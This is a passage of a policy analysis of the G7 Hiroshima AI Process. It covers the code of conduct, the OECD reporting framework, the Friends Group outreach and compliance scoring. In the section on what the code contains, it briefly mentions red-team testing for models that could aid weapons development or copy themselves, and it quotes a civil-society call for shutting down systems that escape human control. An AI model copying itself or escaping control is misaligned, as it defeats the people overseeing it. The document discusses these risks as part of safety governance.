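Japan's Cabinet Office opened a public consultation on the draft principles on 24 October, with a deadline of 5 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened Consultation on International Draft Guiding Principles*. On 30 October, before the consultation closed, the G7 leaders welcomed eleven principles and the code, and called on developers to commit to the code (G7, 2023). Comments made in the last six days came too late to influence that version, although the leaders promised to review both documents as necessary. The leaders may have wanted a finished text before the British AI Safety Summit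 on 1 and 2 November, which they mentioned in their statement, but they did not explain the timing.

The leaders also told ministers to complete a wider policy framework by the end of the year. The ministers endorsed it on 1 December (G7, 2023). It has four parts: the OECD report, the guiding principles, the code of conduct, and joint projects, such as work to counter disinformation. The ministers added a twelfth guiding principle, which asks everyone involved with AI, including users, to improve digital literacy and share information about new risks. They also planned to recruit more governments and propose ways to monitor developers' compliance.

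The ministers called the result the first successful international framework to combine guiding principles and a code of conduct on advanced AI. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2024) described it as the first policy package of its kind that G7 leaders had agreed on. Neither description implies legal force, and the Yomiuri pointed out that each government still had to make its own rules.

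### What the principles and the code contain

The principles are short headings. The G7's voluntary *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* turns each of the first eleven into an action with more detailed guidance. The table's last column gives the nearest equivalent in the Takasaki AI chapter or its annex.

| Action for developers | Nearest equivalent at Takasaki |
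|---|---|
| 1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development and use | A planned workshop on risk assessment and auditing |
| 2. Find and fix vulnerabilities and misuse after release | None |
| 3. Publish what a system can do, its limits and its proper uses | Transparency, as a topic for talks |
| 4. Share information and report incidents | None |
| 5. Adopt and publish risk management policies | "Risk-based" policy, but for governments |
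| 6. Secure systems against theft, intrusion and insiders | None |
| 7. Help users identify AI-generated content, for instance by watermarking | Disinformation, as a topic for talks |
| 8. Give priority to research on reducing risks | A general wish to promote safety and trust |
| 9. Give priority to problems such as climate, health and education | A general wish to benefit people and the planet |
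| 10. Help develop and adopt international technical standards | Clear support for standards |
| 11. Protect personal data and intellectual property | Privacy in general terms, and intellectual property as a topic for talks |

Under the code, a company about to release a new model first tests it in a secure environment, using its own staff and independent outsiders. One method is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system do harm. The testers check, among other things, whether the model could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, break into computer networks, interfere with critical infrastructure, or copy itself. The company reduces the risks it finds and publishes a report on the tests and the model's limits. It restricts access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run a copy. After release, it watches for misuse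 and may pay outsiders who report weaknesses.

The ministers at Takasaki wrote nothing about weapons, models that copy themselves, red-teaming or the security of model weights. For those parts of the Hiroshima code of conduct, the OECD principles and the ministers' declaration gave only a general starting point.

A more likely source for the code is the set of commitments AI companies made at the White House in July 2023. The AI developer Inflection AI wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code builds on existing commitments such as these. The timing fits, because the ministers published their ten draft principles in September. Inflection had a reason to make the connection, since it wanted the commitments to apply worldwide, but the code has far more in common with a list of promises by AI companies than with the Takasaki chapter.

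Between September and October, the negotiators added the eleventh principle, on data and intellectual property, and added incident reporting to the fourth. They also softened the principle on AI-generated content by adding "where technically feasible", and removed environmental risks from the heading on research, though these remain in the code's detailed text.

The code has few firm limits. Developers should not deploy systems in ways that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but the G7 did not define "substantial". Developers also "commit to devote attention" to weapons and the other listed dangers "as appropriate". A company that found a serious danger while testing a model could therefore still have to decide for itself whether the code allowed a release.

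### Would the process have happened without Takasaki?

The G7 leaders already planned to discuss generative AI before the ministers adopted their declaration on 30 April. On 19 April, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida told newspaper executives that ChatGPT would be on the summit agenda and that international rules were needed. The Kyodo news agency reported his remarks, and Reuters relayed them internationally in *Japan's Kishida says ChatGPT will be on G7 summit agenda* (2023). The Japan Times, which had a draft of the Takasaki text, reported the same day that the leaders would probably mention generative AI in their joint statement. EU lawmakers added to the pressure that week by calling for a summit of world leaders on controlling advanced AI.

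Accounts of the launch start at different points. The Yomiuri wrote in December that Kishida had proposed the process at the summit and had put his adviser Hideki Murai in charge of coordinating the ministries. The Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024) also starts with the leaders' direction. *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* (2025), by two MIC officials, Teramura and Iida, starts with the release of ChatGPT and places Takasaki between GPT-4 and the summit. MIC had an interest in stressing a meeting it helped to run, and the government had an interest in crediting the prime minister. But the accounts are compatible, since only the leaders could order the launch and they used terms the ministers had already agreed.

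The ministers saw their meeting as preparation. In paragraph 56 of the declaration, they encouraged the leaders to take note of their discussions, and in September they described their work as building on the April meeting. The Japan Times (2023) also wrote on 16 May that the ministers had laid the groundwork for Hiroshima.

The shared wording is strong evidence of a connection, but weaker evidence that Takasaki caused the process. Japan chaired both the ministers' and the leaders' meetings. Its officials may have decided on talks at leaders' level before 29 April, then used the ministers' meeting to get the other governments to agree to the terms. A draft of the leaders' communiqué from before the ministers met would help settle this.

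Without the meeting, Kishida would probably still have sought a G7 initiative on generative AI, given what he was saying in mid-April. But the negotiators would have had to use the summit or the working group's first weeks to agree on the initiative's topics, the roles of the OECD and GPAI, and whether to aim for consistent rules. Because they had settled those points at Takasaki, the group could start work nine days after the summit ended.

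## What has become of the commitments on AI?

By late 2026, the G7's talks on generative AI had led to a code of conduct and a public reporting system for AI companies, well beyond what the ministers promised at Takasaki. Japan had also brought dozens of other governments into the work. The promises on standards and on a workshop produced few visible results. A company's report under the Hiroshima process does not count as compliance with anyone else's rules.

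### The workshop, the standards and the tools

It is unclear whether the G7 ever held the workshop or roundtable on interoperability. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced action plan for promoting global interoperability between tools for trustworthy AI*, a timeline of what followed Annex 5, has five entries up to December 2023, none of them a workshop. This is weak evidence that none took place, because a tracker of policy texts could easily miss a meeting of experts. The ministers did not mention the workshop in their 2025 and 2026 declarations either. In Paris in May 2026, they said they would start discussions on making AI risk assessment frameworks easier to compare (G7 2026). They presented this as new, although it is close to the workshop's planned agenda.

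There is little sign that the G7 acted on its promises to promote international AI standards, though there is better evidence that companies use them. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution study of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), found that some small developers cited several standards in their reports to look more mature than their size suggested. But firms have commercial reasons to do that whatever the G7 says.

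The work on metrics and tools continued mainly at the OECD, which runs an online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. Since May 2026, companies reporting under the Hiroshima process have been able to cite tools from the catalogue and add their own. OECD staff now support GPAI, whose government delegates listed expanding the catalogue among their priorities, according to an undated OECD summary. UNESCO was the third partner in Annex 5, but the ministers did not mention it in Montreal or Paris.

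### Outreach and the Friends Group

Japan has pursued the outreach to developing countries promised in Annex 5 mainly through the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which Prime Minister Kishida launched at the OECD on 2 May 2024. Its members support the spirit of the Hiroshima principles and code but take on no duties. Habuka and Socol de la Osa count 49 members at the launch, and Teramura and Iida count 56 in May 2025. By March 2026 the group had 66 members, and its attached Partners' Community had 38 companies and other organisations.

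About half of the group's members attended its second in-person meeting, held in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March. *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 34 countries and regions as attending, nine of them with a minister present. The meeting produced a voluntary Action Plan for 2026.

The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) plan includes some new work. Thailand's foreign ministry would hold a second workshop with the OECD to test a policy toolkit on Southeast Asian officials, and the World Bank and MIC would run courses on building AI skills and infrastructure. Much of the rest describes what companies had already done. Autodesk's entry covers the 40 or more transparency cards it had published on its products, and Google's covers its support for model cards and its use of AI on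 social problems.

Japan also works with individual governments. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs brought AI officials from Brazil and six Southeast Asian countries to Japan for a week in March 2026, according to the ministry's *AI Diplomacy*.

The goal in Annex 5 was adoption of the OECD principles, and the reporting rules are a better test of that than membership numbers. An organisation can report only if its country belongs to the OECD or GPAI, or has formally adhered to the OECD principles. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues counted 13 Friends Group countries whose organisations could not report. Three were EU members, whose position was uncertain because the EU itself adheres. The other ten, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Vietnam, had joined Japan's group without formally adhering to the principles, as the Takasaki ministers wanted them to do. This may change for Indonesia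 and Thailand, which have applied to join the OECD.

### From talks to a questionnaire

The talks on generative AI had produced the code of conduct by the end of 2023, but nobody monitored whether companies followed it. In March 2024, at Trento, the G7 ministers, chaired by Italy, asked the OECD for a way to monitor this. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft reporting framework that summer, according to CAIDP. The OECD opened the framework on 7 February 2025.

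The original version was a questionnaire of 39 questions in seven groups:

1. how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks
2. how it manages risks and secures its systems
3. what it publishes about its systems' abilities and limits
4. how it governs itself and handles incidents
5. how it helps people recognise AI-generated content
6. what research it does or funds on safety and social risks
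7. how it promotes wider benefits, such as digital literacy

An organisation decides whether to take part and how much to disclose. It may answer "not applicable", but it cannot skip a question, and it must attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. Under the original rules, OECD staff checked that the organisation was in an eligible country, that every question had an answer and that the links worked. They then published the report in full without checking whether it was true. The OECD could remove an organisation from its list for going more than a year without reporting, or for acting contrary to its own report.

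### Who reported

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025, and MIC listed 20 organisations that July. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were in the first round, as the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* shows, and Amazon followed in October. By the end of the year there were 25 reports. The OECD list had another 35 for 2026 by 19 November.

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026, to 19 November |
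|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| Italy | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 |
| Others | 5 | 5 |

Encouragement from a host government appears to matter a good deal, judging by the figures for France, which chaired the G7 in 2026. But no Italian organisation has reported, even though the framework took shape while Italy was chair.

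Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic reported again in 2026, and Google appears to have done so too. The Canadian developer Cohere joined them. Meta and xAI have not reported in either year, and there are no reports from China. Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had not reported again by 19 November, among them Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks. All three had pledged in May to complete the new version, as had the French developer Mistral AI, which has never reported. Fewer than half of the organisations that made that pledge had a 2026 report on the list. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so some of the missing reports may only be late.

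### What the reports contain, and what version 2.0 changed

Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. They found the answers informative but general, and hard to compare or verify. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed that with material on particular models, and one focused mostly on models, so a customer choosing between two suppliers could easily find that their reports covered different things.

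Part of the problem was that many questions asked whether an organisation did something, not how. Companies tended to say that they had policies on privacy but said little about how they removed personal details from training data. They described red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not separate what they already did from what they planned. Some of the largest developers relied heavily on links to their own documents, which they can change later.

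Google, Microsoft and Amazon all give money to Brookings, and by the time the study was published, one of its contributors had moved to Amazon Web Services. These ties are a reason to trust the study's criticisms more than its praise, which included calling the framework potentially "an important advance".

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. It separates model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that put others' AI to use), so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it. The OECD also simplified the form for small firms and updated it for AI agents, according to its announcement (OECD, 2026). These changes deal with complaints that many questions did not apply to the organisations answering them, but the OECD still does not review or verify what organisations submit.

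### What the compliance scores measure

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto scores how well members keep their summit commitments. For each commitment, a member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for not complying or for acting against the commitment. The researchers average the scores of the eight members, counting the EU, and convert the average to a percentage, so that −1 becomes 0 percent and +1 becomes 100 percent.

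In the *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report*, Hazra and Bisagni (2024) gave the summit an overall compliance score of 96 percent. The score is based on 20 of the leaders' 653 commitments. None of the 20 is specifically about AI, and none is a commitment the ministers made in Takasaki. The closest to AI is a pledge to increase trust in the "digital ecosystem" and counter authoritarian influence. Seven members scored +1 on it and Italy scored 0, for an average of 0.875, or 94 percent.

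AI was only part of the evidence for that score. For Canada, Hazra and Bisagni cited a voluntary code on generative AI and the G7's December 2023 statement on the Hiroshima framework, alongside an awareness month for cyber security. Their method gives governments credit for taking action, whether or not the action achieved anything. Such a score can reveal little. For example, the G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) gave all twenty members assessed, including Russia and China, 100 percent on the G20's 2023 promise to work together on AI governance.

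### Has interoperability advanced?

There has been progress in aligning documents. Singapore's media and technology regulator is working with MIC to map the Hiroshima code onto the AI guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). In such a mapping, officials match the passages that ask for the same thing and mark what only one text asks for. Fayston Preparatory School, a private school in South Korea, is mapping the reporting framework onto the rules that schools work under. Both projects belong to a group study on interoperability in the Friends Group's 2026 plan. The OECD also aligned version 2.0 with other common approaches to risk management.

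A map could save the Osaka water software firm some work by showing which parts of an old answer it can reuse. It would not shorten any legal procedure in France, where the EU's AI Act became binding law after the ministers met in Takasaki. The OECD tells participants that reporting does not amount to compliance or equivalence with other frameworks.

The same holds in Japan. Parliament passed an AI law in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. Its full title refers to promoting AI research and use, and the government is implementing it through a basic plan and guidelines. Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo, who advises the government on those guidelines, told companies that a Hiroshima report does not directly count as compliance with the law but can help them prepare for it. If a report has no legal standing in Japan, which led the process, it is unlikely to have any in the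 EU. In the United States, the NIST framework that the Osaka firm could use is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty that a report could replace.

The G7 therefore has more shared vocabulary than in 2023, and a common form that companies from many countries have filled in. The gap between binding European rules and lighter American and Japanese ones has widened because the European draft became law. In *G7 France*, a book for the 2026 summit, Scott still urged leaders to agree on a "globally interoperable framework", make interoperable reporting compulsory for high-risk AI and recognise one another's security approvals. She is a senior lawyer at Cisco, which sells in all these markets, and her proposals are a fair guide to what companies still lack.

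### The argument over voluntary rules

CAIDP, a member of the Partners' Community, welcomed the Hiroshima process but argued in June 2025 that voluntary commitments would not give people the legal clarity they need to protect their rights. It asked the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law, with bans on AI that violates human rights and a duty to shut down systems that escape human control.

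Yoichi Iida, who chaired the negotiations, defended voluntary reports at a Tokyo event in November 2025. According to Tokyo College's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency*, he argued that they let users, markets and governments see how companies handle safety, and that the resulting trust is worth money to the companies. Ema was more cautious, saying that trust requires a report but that a report does not create trust by itself. She said companies should report even if their systems are incomplete, and improve each year. Naohiro Furukawa, who handles AI governance at the Japanese company ABEJA, said he had noticed things he had overlooked through the exercise. He had also struggled with terms such as "unreasonable risk".

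Takemi argues more broadly in *Cultivating Cooperation through Sustained Dialogue* that the questionnaires, meetings and reports gave governments a common vocabulary, which a summit declaration could not. Governments had been moving in different directions on a technology that nobody fully understood. Takemi describes the foundations of cooperation as "cultivated rather than declared". Takemi has advised the Japanese government, and most of the evidence in the paper is that the meetings and reports took place.

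These are good reasons for a company to take part, but they don't address CAIDP's concern about people harmed by companies that stay out or write vague reports. Iida's argument also depends on customers being able to tell a careful company from a careless one, and Bogen and colleagues found that the reports made this difficult. Companies may not want it to become easier. When University of Tokyo researchers proposed scoring or ranking the reports, participants objected.

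Ema's claim about yearly improvement is easier to test. About sixteen organisations have now reported in both years, so a researcher could check whether their second reports describe better practices or are just better written.

### What remained in Montreal and Paris

The G7's digital ministers issued their two most recent declarations in Montreal on 9 December 2025 and in Paris on 29 May 2026. The table tracks the main Takasaki terms across both.

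| Takasaki, 2023 | Montreal, 2025 | Paris, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Human-centric and trustworthy AI" | Kept, with "secure" and "responsible" added | The same |
| OECD AI Principles as the basis | Absent | Absent |
| "Risk-based" AI policy | Kept | Absent |
| Interoperability between AI frameworks | "Interoperable" only for privacy technology | "Coherence" and "comparability" |
| International AI standards | Standards only for supply chains | A contact group on digital standards |
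| Opposition to AI that undermines democratic values | Absent | Absent |

In Montreal, the G7 (2025) ministers were mostly concerned with economic growth and getting small firms to use AI. They recognised the reporting framework and asked the OECD to help readers understand the reports. The Paris ministers gave more space to the dangers of AI, and listed cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological and radiological capabilities among its possible misuses.

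The drafts of April 2023 aimed at "coherent governance", but the ministers replaced that goal with interoperability. In Paris they returned to the idea of coherence, this time in approaches to assessing, reporting and reducing AI risks, and called the revised framework a key platform for it. This kind of coherence puts no pressure on the EU to soften its law or on the others to pass one, which may be why it was acceptable.

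The politicians and officials Japan sent to Paris ranked below the three ministers who had chaired the Takasaki meeting. Noriko Horiuchi, a state minister (the rank below minister), represented the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. According to the ministry's *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026), she called for more developing countries in the Friends Group and more small firms in the reporting framework. The ministers endorsed both aims.

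The Digital Agency sent its vice-minister for digital policy, Tomiyasu, to the Paris meeting, where he presented the agency's guideline on buying and using generative AI as a model for other countries. The agency's *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2026) also says he described DFFT as a concept behind all four of the meeting's themes. The ministers wrote that governments could speed up their use of AI through procurement guidelines, which private companies could also consult. This is close to Tomiyasu's case for the guideline, although it is not clear from the wording who proposed it. The agency's minister had talked mainly about data at Takasaki, but three years later the agency had its own AI work to promote.
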